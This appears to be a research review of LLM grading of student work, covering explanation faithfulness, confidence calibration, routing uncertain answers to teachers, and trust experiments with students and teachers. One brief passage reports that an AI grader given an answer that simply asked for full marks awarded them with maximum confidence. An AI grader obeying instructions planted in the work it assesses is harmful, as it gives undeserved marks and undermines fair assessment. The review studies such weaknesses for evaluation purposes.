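Bueno and colleagues conclude that SHAP is more faithful. SHAP's choices did carry over better from one model to another, but the largest single effect came from an LLM's own choices, so the results seem to depend on the model as much as on the method. The best engine was barely more accurate than giving every transcript the same middling rating. The experiment is therefore more useful for learning how to test explanations than for deciding which kind a school should use for students' answers.

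Researchers can also change things in an answer that shouldn't affect its score. Walsh and Ivan (2026), in *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?*, did this with 545 short answers from a test that asks students how they would handle a difficult situation, such as a quarrel between the leaders of a group project. Their engine uses LLMs to identify features of an answer and a simple formula to weigh them, giving a score from 1 to 5. Spelling and style aren't supposed to count.

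| Change to the answers | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 3.11 |
| Whole answer repeated | 2.82 |
| Summary of the scenario added | 3.12 |
| Stock phrase about being respectful added | 3.28 |
| Random errors in 30% of the letters | 2.98 |
| Answer to a different question about the same skill | 2.38 |
| Answer to a question about a different skill | 1.69 |

This engine mostly did well. Padding an answer didn't raise its score, and spelling errors had little effect even when the text was barely legible. But answers to the wrong question still averaged 2.38 if they concerned the right skill, and only 13% of them got the lowest score. A teacher would therefore have reason to doubt the engine if it credited a student for "addressing the question". Because Walsh and Ivan work for the company that runs the test, independent researchers have good reason to repeat the experiment.

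Another test is to compare a model's explanations with a human rater's. If both score for the same reasons, their explanations should be most alike when their scores match. *Comparison of Scoring Rationales Between Large Language Models and Human Raters* tested this with seven LLMs and 30 emails that American college students wrote in Chinese. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the average similarity to the human's explanation was 0.57 when the scores matched and 0.62 when they were a point apart (1 means identical). Five of the other six models showed the same pattern. The paper's tables don't support its discussion section, which states the opposite.

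The sample is small, and the similarity measure is crude, since it could treat "many grammar errors" and "few grammar errors" as close because both are about grammar errors. Still, the results don't support assuming that a model that scores a response correctly has also identified the right reasons for the score.

### What an AI judge of writing responds to

Some AI scoring involves no rubric levels or rationale. No More Marking, a British company, has AI judges compare two pieces of children's writing and pick the better one. Anyone who wants to know which qualities these judges favor has to infer them from their choices.

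*The black box of AI assessment* (Christodoulou, 2026), written with the company's chief executive, Chris Wheadon, argues that the AI rewards broadly the same qualities as people. The AI agrees with human judges on 82–83% of comparisons, while two humans agree with each other on about 85%. Its results also show children's writing improving quickly at first and then more slowly, as earlier research would predict. Christodoulou reviews the largest disagreements after each assessment and finds that most come from people pressing the wrong button or being misled by bad handwriting.

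This is decent evidence that the results are sensible, but weaker evidence about the reasons behind them. The article gives the extreme example of an AI that measures only the length of an essay. Its scores would probably match human scores fairly often, and they would also rise with age, because older children tend to write more.

The essay study by Rangel and Davalos makes this extreme case less likely. Human scores correlated with essay length at 0.73, compared with a typical 0.42 for the 18 open-weight models. After the researchers allowed for length, the models' scores still correlated with human scores, typically at 0.36. But those models scored American essays instead of comparing pairs, so the company's judges could behave differently.

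Deliberate attempts to fool the AI would be more direct evidence. Christodoulou has looked for a way to get an undeserved top mark and hasn't found one, but the company lists systematic testing as future work. For now, people make a tenth of the judgements and see each piece of writing twice. The company sells this system, so outside testing would be stronger evidence than its own.

### Calibration of confidence ratings

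Confidence ratings are calibrated if they match how often the engine is right. Of all the scores with a confidence of 80%, for example, 80% should be correct. Researchers usually measure this with the expected calibration error (ECE). They sort the scores into groups by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and the share correct in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

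$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl|\text{share correct}_b - \text{average confidence}_b\bigr|$$

Here *n* is the number of scores and *n_b* is the number in group *b*. An invented engine that scores 100 answers might produce this:

| Average confidence | Scores | Correct | Share correct | Gap | Gap × share of all scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 50 | 40 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.075 |
| 0.75 | 30 | 21 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.015 |
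| 0.55 | 20 | 11 | 0.55 | 0.00 | 0.000 |

The calibration error is 0.075 + 0.015 = 0.09. Most of it comes from overconfidence in the top group, which a teacher is least likely to check.

To be useful, confidence ratings must also be higher for right scores than for wrong ones, which a low calibration error doesn't guarantee. This engine scored 72 of the 100 answers correctly, so it could report a confidence of 0.72 for every answer and have a calibration error of zero, but the teacher wouldn't know which answers to check. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen right score has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so an AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

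*When Can We Trust LLM Graders?* (Vasquez Ferrer, Turgut and colleagues, March 2026) compared three ways to get a confidence rating from seven open-weight models. The models judged whether students' answers met a point in the rubric, using one collection of long chemistry answers and two of short answers about science and electronics. The first method was to ask the model for a number from 1 to 10, the second was to run the model five times and count how often the runs agreed, and the third was to use the probability the model had assigned to its answer of "yes" or "no".

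Asking the model how confident it was worked best, with an average calibration error of 0.166, compared with 0.229 for repeated runs and 0.235 for the probabilities. It did best on all three collections, for both small and large models. Repeated runs did badly because all five agreed 89.5% of the time, although only about three-quarters of the verdicts were right, so the model sometimes made the same mistake in all five runs.

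Even the best method, the large models' stated confidence, was only a little better than guessing at separating right verdicts from wrong ones, with an average AUC of 0.61 to 0.64 depending on the collection. Most confidence ratings were above 0.8, so a teacher who checks only verdicts rated below 0.5 would check almost none. If a school wanted at most 5% of the accepted verdicts to be wrong, the best set-ups could handle only 11% to 20% of the answers without a person.

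Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026) got a different ranking in *Confidence Estimation in Automatic Short Answer Grading with LLMs*. They tested one model on part of the same science collection, but first adjusted each type of rating using about 450 answers that people had already graded. Afterwards, repeated runs had a lower calibration error (0.029) than stated confidence (0.051).

They also built a combined rating that factored in whether people had given mixed grades to similar answers. Its average error, 0.044, was slightly higher than that of repeated runs, but its worst gap for any group was 0.10 instead of 0.28. When the researchers set aside the 40% of answers with the lowest combined ratings, accuracy on the rest rose from 70% to about 90%.

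The two studies are compatible. A teacher with no graded answers has to use the raw confidence ratings, and asking the model for them is easy and reasonable. A testing programme with hundreds of graded answers should use those answers to adjust the ratings, and can probably get a more accurate measure than the model's stated confidence alone.

### Sending uncertain answers to a teacher

Confidence ratings are mainly used to decide which answers a person should grade. *CHiL(L)Grader* (Raikote, Randl and colleagues, 2026) describes the method that CHiLLER later used. The engine calculates a probability for every possible grade, picks the most likely grade, and uses that grade's probability as the confidence rating. It accepts the grade if the rating is above a threshold and otherwise sends the answer to a teacher.

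Before this, the developers adjust the ratings with a method called temperature scaling. It divides the logarithm of each grade's probability by a number *T* and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. If there are only two possible grades, with probabilities of 0.90 and 0.10, a *T* of 2 changes these to 0.75 and 0.25. This changes the confidence but not the predicted grade. The developers choose the *T* that gives the lowest calibration error on answers that a teacher has graded. On three collections of answers, temperature scaling reduced the error from 0.270 to 0.094, from 0.097 to 0.046 and from 0.089 to 0.084.

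Raikote and colleagues tested the finished CHiLLER system on a data-mining exam from spring 2025, with a threshold of 0.50. A *T* chosen from earlier years had made the engine overconfident on this exam, so they had to choose a new one. These are the results for the 180 answers that they had kept back for the test, worked out from the paper's percentages:

| Engine's grade compared with the teacher's | Accepted | Sent to a teacher | Total |
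|---|---|---|---|
| Same | 124 | 10 | 134 |
| One mark off | 24 | 10 | 34 |
| Two or more marks off | 3 | 9 | 12 |
| Total | 151 | 29 | 180 |

The system sent 16.1% of the answers for review, and these included 9 of the 12 large errors. A random check of the same size would have found about two. But the system missed 27 of the 46 wrong grades, most of them one mark off. With a threshold of 0.60, the teacher would have reviewed 53 answers and caught 11 of the 12 large errors.

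The 16.1% also leaves out most of the teacher's grading. The exam had 976 answers, and the researchers used the teacher's grades for the other 796 to train the engine and adjust its confidence. Counting those, a person graded 825 of the 976 answers, or 85%. The system could save much more time in a larger exam, or if it needed fewer graded answers first, but this test doesn't show how well it would work in those cases.

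In live use, errors the system misses would become students' grades. A teacher might notice one by opening an accepted answer, or a student might complain, but a student whose mark is too high has little reason to. The system learns from the grades teachers correct, so the next version won't learn from a confident mistake that nobody notices.

Randomly checking accepted answers, as Texas does, would partly help. Checking a tenth of the 151 accepted answers would find, on average, 0.3 of the three large errors. Over many exams, that is enough to estimate how often the engine is wrong, but it corrects very few of the wrong scores, so students still need a way to appeal.

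A high confidence rating doesn't rule out cheating. When the researchers gave a less thoroughly trained version of the engine an answer that simply asked for full marks, it gave full marks with the maximum confidence rating.

### The case for rationales that a teacher can check

A rationale can still be useful even if it doesn't reflect how the system produced the score. A teacher can check a comment such as "The pupil doesn't explain how pythons differ" against the answer in seconds. People accept human markers' comments in much the same way, since they can't inspect a marker's thoughts but can check whether the comments fit the essay and the rubric.

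Research outside grading gives this argument some support. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) found that models' explanations helped people predict how the model would answer a changed question, despite concerns about whether the explanations were faithful. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) also argues that such explanations help predict behaviour, and criticises common tests of faithfulness for using unrealistic changes to the text. An explanation that helps people predict what a model will do probably carries some information about the model.

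Whether a teacher can catch a grading error by checking the rationale depends on the kind of error. If the rationale is wrong that a pupil never mentioned what pythons eat, a teacher who checks the answer will catch the mistake. A teacher who knows the rubric will also catch a criticism of spelling if the rubric doesn't cover spelling. But a rationale such as "shows partial understanding" fits almost any answer worth 1 point, so the teacher has nothing to check. And if the engine missed a good point in the answer's last paragraph, the rationale won't include it, so the teacher will find it only by reading the whole answer.

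Bias is the hardest error to catch by checking a system's explanations. Suppose an engine marks down essays with non-native phrasing and explains each low score with "the argument needs more development". That is true of almost any school essay, so a teacher checking the explanations would accept each one. Only a comparison of scores between native and non-native writers would reveal the pattern.

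An AI's rationale is good enough for reviewing a single score if it is specific, the teacher can check it against the student's answer, and the teacher reads that answer too. Experiments are needed to find out whether teachers do this in practice or just become more willing to accept the score. The rationale can't show that the scoring engine is fair. A school that shows a rationale to students should present it as a reason they can check against their answer, not as an account of how the AI decided.

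## Experiments that tell students about the grader

Schools that explain their scoring engine, or publish how often it agrees with teachers, usually hope that students will trust the scores more. Researchers have tested this by giving randomly chosen students extra information about the grader and comparing their trust with that of other students. Most effects are small or doubtful, and the experiments rarely show whether the students who trusted the grader more had good reason to.

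### Three amounts of information about a grade

*How Much Information?* (Kizilcec, 2016) reports an experiment based on an incident in a large university class. Some teaching assistants had graded more harshly than others, and their students were upset. The instructor promised a statistical adjustment, which calmed the students until they saw their original and adjusted grades and got upset again.

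The experiment tested peer grades adjusted by software, not grades from an LLM. Learners in an online course wrote an essay, graded several classmates' essays and graded their own. Software then combined the classmates' grades, correcting for how harsh and accurate each classmate was. Each of 103 learners saw the resulting grade with one of three amounts of information. On the same page, they rated how well they understood the grading, how fair and accurate it was, and how much they trusted their classmates to grade fairly. The average of these ratings, on a scale from 0 to 6, was the measure of trust.

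| Information | Learners | What they saw | Trust if graded below expectation | Trust of the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 39 | The grade, described as the one their peers gave | 3.02 | 4.18 |
| Medium | 34 | The grade and an explanation of the adjustment | 3.72 | 3.70 |
| High | 30 | The same explanation, plus each peer's grade and how the software adjusted it | 2.77 | 3.89 |

Learners counted as graded below expectation if their grade was more than two points lower than their own estimate. When given little information, these learners trusted the system much less than the others did. The gap disappeared when learners received an explanation, but returned when they received the full figures. Kizilcec concluded that designers should offer some transparency but not too much. The extra figures may have confused learners, who said they understood the grading less well when they had them.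 The figures may also have drawn attention away from the fair procedure and back to the bad grade.

This is a lot to conclude from 103 people. The published statistics imply that only about 20 learners in the low group and 15 in the high group were disappointed. Across all learners, the amount of information had no significant effect on trust (p = 0.42, where p is the chance of a difference at least this large if the information had no effect). The "not too much" reading depends on how the amount of information combined with disappointment to affect trust (p = 0.035).

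If half of the medium group were also disappointed, the rise in disappointed learners' trust from 3.02 to 3.72 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.1 to 1.5, so the explanation may not have helped them at all. The fall from 3.72 to 2.77 is only a little more certain, with an interval of roughly 0.1 to 1.8. The gap also closed partly because the other learners trusted the system less, at 3.70 instead of 4.18, though that difference could also be due to chance.

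The wording of the explanations also matters. The medium explanation presented the adjustment as a correction for "easy/harsh graders", which is reassuring as well as informative, and Kizilcec suspects that the reassurance may have been necessary. The sentence shown to the low group was misleading, because the software had adjusted their grades too. Yet trust was highest among learners in this group who got the grade they expected.

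### Accuracy statements and general explanations

Conijn, Kahr and Snijders (2023), in *The Effects of Explanations in Automated Essay Scoring Systems on Student Trust and Motivation*, tested explanations in software that grades essays. They first asked students what they needed to know, then used the answers to design a global explanation in full sentences and an accuracy statement. Neither changed students' trust or motivation compared with no explanation. Trust and motivation depended on the grade, especially on the gap between the system's grade and the one students had estimated for themselves.

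One null result can't rule out a small benefit. But these explanations had a better chance of helping than most, because the researchers based them on what students had asked for.

Orgill, Rice and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Transparency on Students' Perceptions of AI Graders*, ran a similar test with an LLM. Students in an introductory computing course at a large American university read short pieces of code and explained in plain English what each did. A grader based on GPT-4 marked each explanation right or wrong and suggested improvements. By random assignment, 81 students read a notice about the grader, while the other 74 learned only that an AI would grade them.

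The notice told students that the developers had used earlier students' answers and that the graders "achieve similar accuracy to human graders". It also said the grader judged the overall meaning of an answer and did not look for key words. Because the graders "are occasionally wrong", the notice invited students to reword any answer that the grader rejected. Students then took a short quiz on the notice, with several attempts allowed. Above each question, they saw how many real answers the researchers had tested the grader on and how accurate it had been.

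At the end, both groups rated a list of statements from −2 (disagree) to 2 (agree). These are the ones that bear most directly on the grader:

| Statement | With notice | Without notice | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| The grading I received was accurate | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.027 |
| The feedback helped me improve my explanations | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.083 |
| I am satisfied with the grader | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.61 |
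| I would like it for exam preparation | 1.07 | 0.95 | 0.37 |
| I would like it to grade my exams | 0.78 | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| I would rather wait a week for a human | −0.02 | −0.05 | 0.98 |

Only the first difference is statistically significant, and Orgill and colleagues compared the groups on nine statements. If the groups did not really differ and the nine comparisons were independent, there would still be a 37% chance of at least one p-value below 0.05.

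Even if the difference is real, students may have just been repeating what they had read, either from memory or out of politeness. Shortly before rating the grader's accuracy, they had read that it was about as accurate as a human, passed a quiz that covered this point, and seen an accuracy figure with every question. The notice didn't change whether students wanted the grader to grade their exams, though it might have if it had changed what they believed about the grader.

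Orgill and colleagues offer another explanation for that last result. The course already used an automated grader, and students could appeal its marks to the staff, so they may have felt safe with AI grading regardless of its accuracy. Students who can't appeal might respond differently.

The written comments are another reason to doubt that the notice changed many minds. Among the students who commented, 26% of those with the notice and 30% of those without it complained that the grader was too strict. Some said they had lost the mark over a single missing or misspelled word. Either they didn't believe that the grader ignored key words, or it didn't always ignore them.

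The accuracy figures were also less certain than they looked. The researchers aimed to test the grader on at least 20 answers per question and to keep its accuracy above 80%. If it marks 16 of 20 answers correctly, its true accuracy could plausibly be from 58% to 92%. A student who reads "80%" can't tell this unless the notice includes the range.

*The Effects of SHAP Mechanism Disclosure on Trust in LLM Scoring* (2026), a poster at the American Educational Research Association's annual meeting, describes a third experiment. Telling students how the SHAP method divides a score among features of the essay did significantly raise their stated trust in an LLM essay scorer. Trust was highest among students with moderate skill in computational thinking, but the effect of the disclosure didn't depend on that skill.

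That rise in trust may not be good, because SHAP doesn't show whether an engine rewarded the right things. A student who trusts the scores more after learning about SHAP may be responding to a method that looks serious, and a bad engine could use the same method just as easily.

### The grade that students expected

In both Kizilcec's experiment and Conijn and colleagues', the grade affected trust more clearly than the information did. In Kizilcec's data, a grade below expectation accounts for about 12% of the variation in trust that the other factors don't explain. The amount of information by itself accounts for about 2%.

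This makes average trust a poor measure of a scoring engine. In Kizilcec's low-information group, disappointed learners averaged 3.02 and the rest 4.18. At those levels, average trust would be 3.95 in a class where 20% of students were disappointed and 3.48 in one where 60% were, even with the same system and the same information. A testing company could therefore raise average trust by scoring generously, without making its scores more accurate. When a vendor reports that students trust its AI, the grades those students received help in interpreting the claim.

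Disappointment isn't evidence of a wrong score either, because many people overrate their own essays. But some disappointed students did receive a wrong score. Score compression, for instance, would disappoint good writers. An explanation that calms all disappointed students would also calm those who should appeal. None of the experiments above separated students who had received a wrong score from students who had expected too much.

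Grades also affect how students compare AI with human graders. In *Fairness perceptions of AI in grading systems*, Jones-Jang, Chung and colleagues (2025) presented 228 South Korean college students with a high or low grade from either an AI or a professor. Students generally considered the AI less fair. Those who were unhappy with the existing grading system were more open to AI grading, especially after a low grade. Students with high grades preferred professors no matter how unhappy they were with the system.

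The low-graded students' interest in AI may therefore have little to do with how it works. A student who thinks the professors are unfair might welcome almost any other grader, and a notice about training data or rubrics wouldn't address that complaint.

In one experiment, evidence of reliability did have a large positive effect of its own on students' choices, though who marked the work mattered most. *AI-assisted marking in higher education* had 340 students choose repeatedly between imaginary marking arrangements that differed in who marked the work, whether there was objective evidence of reliability, whether the marking recognised creativity, how quickly results arrived, and whether feedback from several sources was combined. Students consistently preferred a human and an AI together, and strongly rejected an AI alone.

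This seems to contradict the null result for Conijn and colleagues' accuracy statement, but students comparing imaginary arrangements have no grade to react to and see the reliability evidence listed next to a few other features, while students who have just received a grade already have a strong opinion about the system. If that explains the difference, accuracy figures will influence students more when a university is deciding whether to adopt an engine than when they appear under a finished score.

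### Labels that say AI or human

The simplest information a student can get is whether a person or an AI assessed their work. Comparing feedback written by AI with feedback written by people doesn't reveal the effect of this label, because the feedback itself differs too. Morris and Maes (2026), in *Same Feedback, Different Source*, point out this problem in a 2025 review by Kaliisa and colleagues, which covered 41 studies and found no significant difference in learning between students with AI feedback and students with human feedback. If one source gave better advice but had a less welcome label, the two effects could have cancelled out.

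One way to separate the two is to let students rate the feedback before and after they learn who wrote it. Nazaretsky, Mejia-Domenzain, Swamy and colleagues (2025), in *Who Gives Feedback Matters*, did this with 472 students from a range of subjects. Each student received two pieces of feedback on their own writing, one from a teacher and one from an AI, according to a blog summary by Glessmer (2025), *Currently reading Nazaretsky et al. (2026)*. Before the researchers revealed the sources, most students credited the teacher with whichever piece they thought was better. Afterwards, ratings of the AI feedback fell and ratings of the teacher's feedback rose. The pattern was similar for men and women, and across subjects and levels of study.

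The wording of the feedback stayed the same, so its quality can't explain the change. But the method may exaggerate the effect of the label, because students who rate feedback, learn its source and immediately rate it again can easily guess that the researchers are interested in the source.

Part of the change is also reasonable. Ratings of the AI feedback fell, especially for genuineness, meaning how authentic and sincere it seemed. A student can decide that a chatbot's praise isn't sincere and still consider its corrections accurate. Calling the whole drop a bias against AI confuses these two judgements.

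*Evaluating Trust in AI, Human, and Co-produced Feedback Among Undergraduate Students* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) used the same before-and-after method with 91 psychology students and added a third kind of feedback that a person wrote and an AI improved. The students generally found the AI feedback and the mixed feedback more useful and objective than the human feedback. After they learned the sources, only the AI feedback seemed less genuine to them.

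In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, the person wrote the feedback and the AI polished it, but in most marking software the AI proposes a mark and a teacher approves it. The result therefore doesn't quite show that universities can use AI without losing students' goodwill as long as a person is involved. "Human and AI" could describe either arrangement, so an honest label has to include what the person did.

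Students' previous experience of AI also mattered. Those who had used AI for education trusted all three kinds of feedback more, but those with more general experience of AI found feedback less useful and credible. In a February 2026 pilot of *Same Feedback, Different Source*, people's ratings of feedback labelled as AI correlated strongly (0.85) with how much they had trusted AI beforehand. A label may partly just remind students of what they already think about AI, though the pilot had only 25 participants, so the true correlation could be a good deal lower.

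Morris and Maes's main experiment is better designed because each person saw only one label. They recruited 150 adults online for a beginners' tutorial in making pictures with code, and analysed the 148 who submitted any code, whose average age was 37. The LLM Claude Sonnet 4 wrote all the feedback from the same kind of prompt. One group received feedback labelled as AI after five seconds, a second received feedback labelled as AI after a minute, and a third received feedback labelled as a human teaching assistant's after a minute. The delays matter because AI feedback normally arrives at once, so in earlier experiments a difference between labels could have come from the wait.

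Of the 50 people whose feedback was labelled as human, 23 didn't believe the label. The 27 who believed it or weren't sure spent about 28% longer on each part of the tutorial than people who had waited just as long for feedback labelled as AI. This difference (p = 0.013) was not significant at the 0.01 threshold that Morris and Maes had set in advance to allow for testing five outcomes. The 23 who didn't believe the label wrote shorter and simpler programs than people who knew their feedback came from an AI, and 26% of the 23 admitted to skimming the feedback.

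The participants decided for themselves whether to believe the human label, so those who believed it may have differed from the rest from the start. Perhaps people who were less interested in the tutorial were also more suspicious. Morris and Maes found no difference in the background they measured, such as experience with code and opinions of AI, but groups of 27 and 23 people are too small to rule one out. We therefore can't conclude that a believable human label motivates people or that an unbelievable one puts them off.

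It is safer to compare everyone who received the human label with the group that waited equally long for AI feedback. Students who believed the label spent 0.61 standard deviations more time on task than that group, and students who disbelieved it spent 0.70 less. Weighted by group size, the overall effect is roughly zero. The same calculation for program complexity gives a difference of about 0.2 standard deviations against the human label. Falsely claiming that a person wrote the feedback is dishonest and, on these figures, gains a course nothing on average.

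The label also made little difference to how helpful people found the feedback. On a scale of 1 to 5, believers rated it 4.44, compared with 4.21 for the AI label with the same delay, and the difference was not significant. That contrasts with the clear drop in Nazaretsky and colleagues' study. The sample may have been too small to detect a modest effect, or a label may matter less when people have no other label to compare it with.

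Older research also suggests that labels affect opinions more than learning. *Can a Robot Really Care About Me?* (2026) cites a 2009 study by Lipnevich and Smith, who gave students detailed feedback on their essays and attributed it to either an instructor or a computer. The label had little effect on how well the students then did. The study long predates LLMs, so students' expectations of a computer will have changed.

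These findings may not apply to labels on test questions, because students would read those before answering. A student who knows that an AI wrote a confusing question might suspect an error and waste time looking for it. Another might answer more calmly, knowing that the confusion could come from the question. The finding that some feedback seems less sincere doesn't help predict which reaction is more common.

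### Telling right marks from wrong ones

In the experiments with notices and explanations, researchers mainly reported what students thought of the grader as a whole, not which of its marks they accepted. Orgill and colleagues asked students whether the grading was accurate, but didn't compare their answers with its actual accuracy. So the students without the notice might have underestimated the grader, or those with it might have overestimated it.

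Li, Hsu and colleagues, in *Am I Wrong, or Is the Autograder Wrong?* (2023), did check whether students judged particular marks correctly. Like Orgill and colleagues, they had students explain code in plain English, but they used an older grader that scores answers by their words and pairs of words and is about 87% accurate. To produce enough errors, they set the grader to pass every answer to two questions and fail every answer to two others. Experts later checked which answers were right.

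The researchers interviewed 30 students and collected 40 complete online surveys from others. After excluding some for reasons such as failed attention checks, they analysed 29 interviews and 36 surveys. In the interviews, students saw the mark for each answer and then said whether they thought the answer was right. Students who took the survey could press a button to report a grading mistake.

| Student's answer | Grader's mark | Students who judged their answer correctly, interviews | The same, survey |
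|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 50 of 51 | 57 of 57 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 64 of 94 | 68 of 88 |
| Right | Wrong | 29 of 37 | 10 of 19 |
| Wrong | Right | 16 of 50 | 2 of 52 |

Students were good at noticing when the grader had wrongly failed them, at least in the interviews, but bad at noticing when it had wrongly passed them. The survey figures understate how often students noticed mistakes, because 17 of the 36 participants later said they had noticed some without reporting them. After excluding these participants and adjusting for other differences, Li and colleagues estimate that survey participants had about a 20% chance of noticing an undeserved pass, compared with 37% for interviewees.

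Students missed undeserved passes partly because they often skipped the model answer shown after each question once they saw that they had passed. But many who read it still missed the error because their own answer looked similar enough. Stronger students were slightly worse at spotting undeserved passes than weaker ones, perhaps because they were more confident.

An undeserved pass in a practice exercise harms the student's learning. After finishing all the practice questions, students answered a slightly changed version of each one. For survey participants who had got the first version wrong, an undeserved pass cut the estimated chance of getting the second one right from 37% to 16%. In the interviews, where students had to think aloud about their answers, that chance fell from 40% to 29%. Failing a right answer also did harm in the survey, but had no clear effect in the interviews.

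The interview figures also show how to test appropriate reliance, by comparing how often students accept right and wrong marks. Students accepted 114 of the 145 right marks (79%) and 42 of the 87 wrong ones (48%), a gap of about 30 percentage points. A useful notice would widen this gap. A notice that only made students more trusting would raise both percentages, and a questionnaire would record that as a success.

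Li and colleagues didn't vary what students knew about the grader, so their study can't show whether any notice widens the gap. It does reveal a weakness in the notice that Orgill and colleagues later wrote, which warned students that the grader might wrongly reject an answer. Students already suspected this. Li and colleagues' interviewees guessed, on average, that their grader failed 37% of right answers but passed only 11% of wrong ones. Orgill and colleagues' notice included nothing specific about wrong answers that pass, which students are least likely to catch by themselves.

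Combining the two experiments would fill the gap. Researchers would give half the students a notice that covers both kinds of mistake, plant some wrong marks, and ask students about each mark in turn. If the notice raised the chance of noticing an undeserved pass from 37% to 50%, the researchers would need about 230 undeserved passes in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. Li and colleagues' participants each saw about 1.6 undeserved passes, so this would take about 150 students per group, or somewhat more because judgements by the same student tend to be similar. That is roughly twice the size of Orgill and colleagues' experiment, but a single large university course could provide enough students.

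## Experiments with teachers who check AI scores

In many schools, a teacher can change an AI's score before the student sees it. Vendors cite this check when they defend AI grading, and the EU's AI Act will require schools to assign this check to someone competent. But a teacher may still leave a wrong score unchanged. Researchers have started to test how often that happens, and whether it depends on what the teacher knows about the score.

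### The same wrong mark from a colleague or an AI

*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) reports the largest of these experiments, with 1,339 teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw one student's exercise in their own subject area, already marked 5 out of 10. A randomly assigned label attributed the mark to either a colleague or an algorithmic grading system.

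The mark of 5 was always wrong. A list on the page showed which of the exercise's five parts the student had got right. About half the teachers saw four right answers, so the work deserved 8 and the 5 was harsh. The others saw one right answer, so the work deserved 2 and the 5 was lenient. The teachers then entered the grade they thought the work should get.

The researchers measured how far the teacher's grade was from the fair one. If the work deserved an 8, a teacher who left the 5 unchanged was 3 points off, and one who raised it to 7 was 1 point off.

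| | Average error, colleague label | Average error, AI label | Estimated effect of the AI label (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harsh mark, 677 teachers | 1.39 | 1.59 | +0.30 (0.10 to 0.50) |
| Lenient mark, 662 teachers | 1.93 | 1.81 | −0.11 (−0.63 to 0.41) |

With harsh marks, the remaining error averaged 1.386 points under the colleague label and 1.586 under the AI label, a difference of 0.200 points, or 14%. The estimated effect of the AI label was larger, at 0.302 points, or 22% of the average error under the colleague label.

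The two figures differ because random assignment doesn't make groups identical. Suppose that mathematics teachers correct marks better than language teachers, and that the AI group happens to include more of them. In this invented example, the AI label adds 0.3 points to the error in both subjects:

| | Colleague label: share of teachers | Colleague label: average error | AI label: share of teachers | AI label: average error |
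|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 50% | 1.0 | 62.5% | 1.3 |
| Languages | 50% | 1.8 | 37.5% | 2.1 |
| All teachers | 100% | 1.4 | 100% | 1.6 |

The overall averages differ by only 0.2 because the extra mathematics teachers lower the AI group's average. In the real data, comparing teachers within the same county and subject field gives an effect of 0.264 points. Also adjusting for age, education, experience, usual leniency and a few other traits raises it to 0.300 (0.302 in the paper's text). This adjustment is standard, but the 22% is still a rough figure because the confidence interval runs from about 8% to 36%.

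The result for lenient marks is even less precise. The difference between the labels wasn't significant, but the interval includes an effect as large as the one for harsh marks. In a model that combined both halves of the experiment, the label did matter more for harsh marks.

Teachers also corrected less of the error when the mark was too lenient, regardless of who had supposedly given it. Perhaps many of them don't like giving a 2. The experiment with planted grading errors found that students rarely notice undeserved passes either, so a lenient mistake has a good chance of getting past both teachers and students.

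### A low opinion of the AI, but fewer corrections

After entering their grade, the teachers rated the AI or colleague that had given the 5 on ability, fairness, intent and responsibility, and rated how well they themselves understood its reasoning. They rated the AI lower than the colleague, by around 2 points on an 11-point scale for several of these qualities when the mark was lenient. Monash University's press release about the experiment, *Study finds people more likely to trust AI than humans*, has a misleading headline, because these teachers trusted the AI less than the colleague even though they corrected its harsh marks less.

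Goulas and colleagues suggest that a strict AI looks competent. They tested this with a mediation analysis, which multiplies how much the AI label changed the rating of the grader's ability by how much the remaining error changed with that rating. The product was 0.218 points, or 73% of the label's total effect.

This doesn't fit well with the ratings. The paper also reports that teachers rated the AI's ability below the colleague's even when the mark was harsh, which would make the first number negative. The product can then be positive only if the second number is also negative, meaning that teachers with a lower opinion of the grader left more of the error in place. Teachers who deferred to the AI because they thought it was competent would do nearly the opposite. The teachers also gave their ratings after grading, so some may have been justifying the grade they had just given.

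Teachers thought less of a harsh colleague than of a lenient one, but their opinion of the AI was the same in both cases. This suggests another explanation, that teachers were annoyed by a harsh colleague but not by a harsh AI. The 22% may then come partly from the extra effort they put into correcting the colleague's mark. A third group, given a 5 from an unnamed source, would have helped to separate these explanations.

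### What one exercise can show

Because the page listed the right and wrong answers, the teachers didn't have to find the scoring mistake, only act on it. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of whether teachers can spot a bad score in an ordinary essay. It does show that seeing the evidence isn't enough to make teachers fully correct a score. When a score was 3 points too low, the average teacher corrected only about half of the error under either label.

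This experiment can't measure appropriate reliance, because no teacher saw a correct AI mark. A teacher who distrusts AI enough to re-mark everything would do very well in it, but in a real class might also change many correct marks.

Nothing depended on the grade. The typical teacher finished the survey in about seven minutes, and the researchers gave €0.50 to charity for each one completed. Teachers might take more care when grading their own students, or less care at the end of a pile of eighty scripts.

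The label's effect was clear among teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree, taught humanities or felt confident with technology, and close to zero among the rest. Goulas and colleagues advise caution because the intervals for some of these groups overlap. Still, the result gives schools no reason to assume that teachers who are confident with technology will be better at checking AI scores.

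### Percentages and red highlighting

Marking software often adds numbers and colours to a label, and these can affect a grade even when they have little to do with the quality of the work.

Du, Liu and Xian (2026), in *Automation bias in teachers’ evaluation of student writing*, gave 214 university teachers the same Chinese course paper about online education, along with an invented report from an AI detector. The report put the share of the paper written by AI at either 7% or 87%. For about half the teachers, it also marked four conventional but correct sentences in red, with wording that suggested a manual review.

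Teachers who saw an AI score of 87% gave the paper lower marks for overall quality, originality, language and logical structure. A teacher who believes that a machine wrote the paper has grounds to mark it down for originality. But an argument is equally logical whoever wrote it, so the lower marks for structure suggest that the score affected how teachers read the text. The red highlighting also affected their marks for language.

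This was one paper of middling quality, and the two percentages were far apart. Only 16 of the 214 teachers had used an AI detector before, so most had little experience to help them judge how much weight to give the number. An AI score also differs from a detection rate because it is at least meant to measure quality. But highlighted words are a common way to explain AI scores, and a teacher could easily take the highlighting as a sign that something is wrong with the sentence.

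### Step-by-step explanations and summaries

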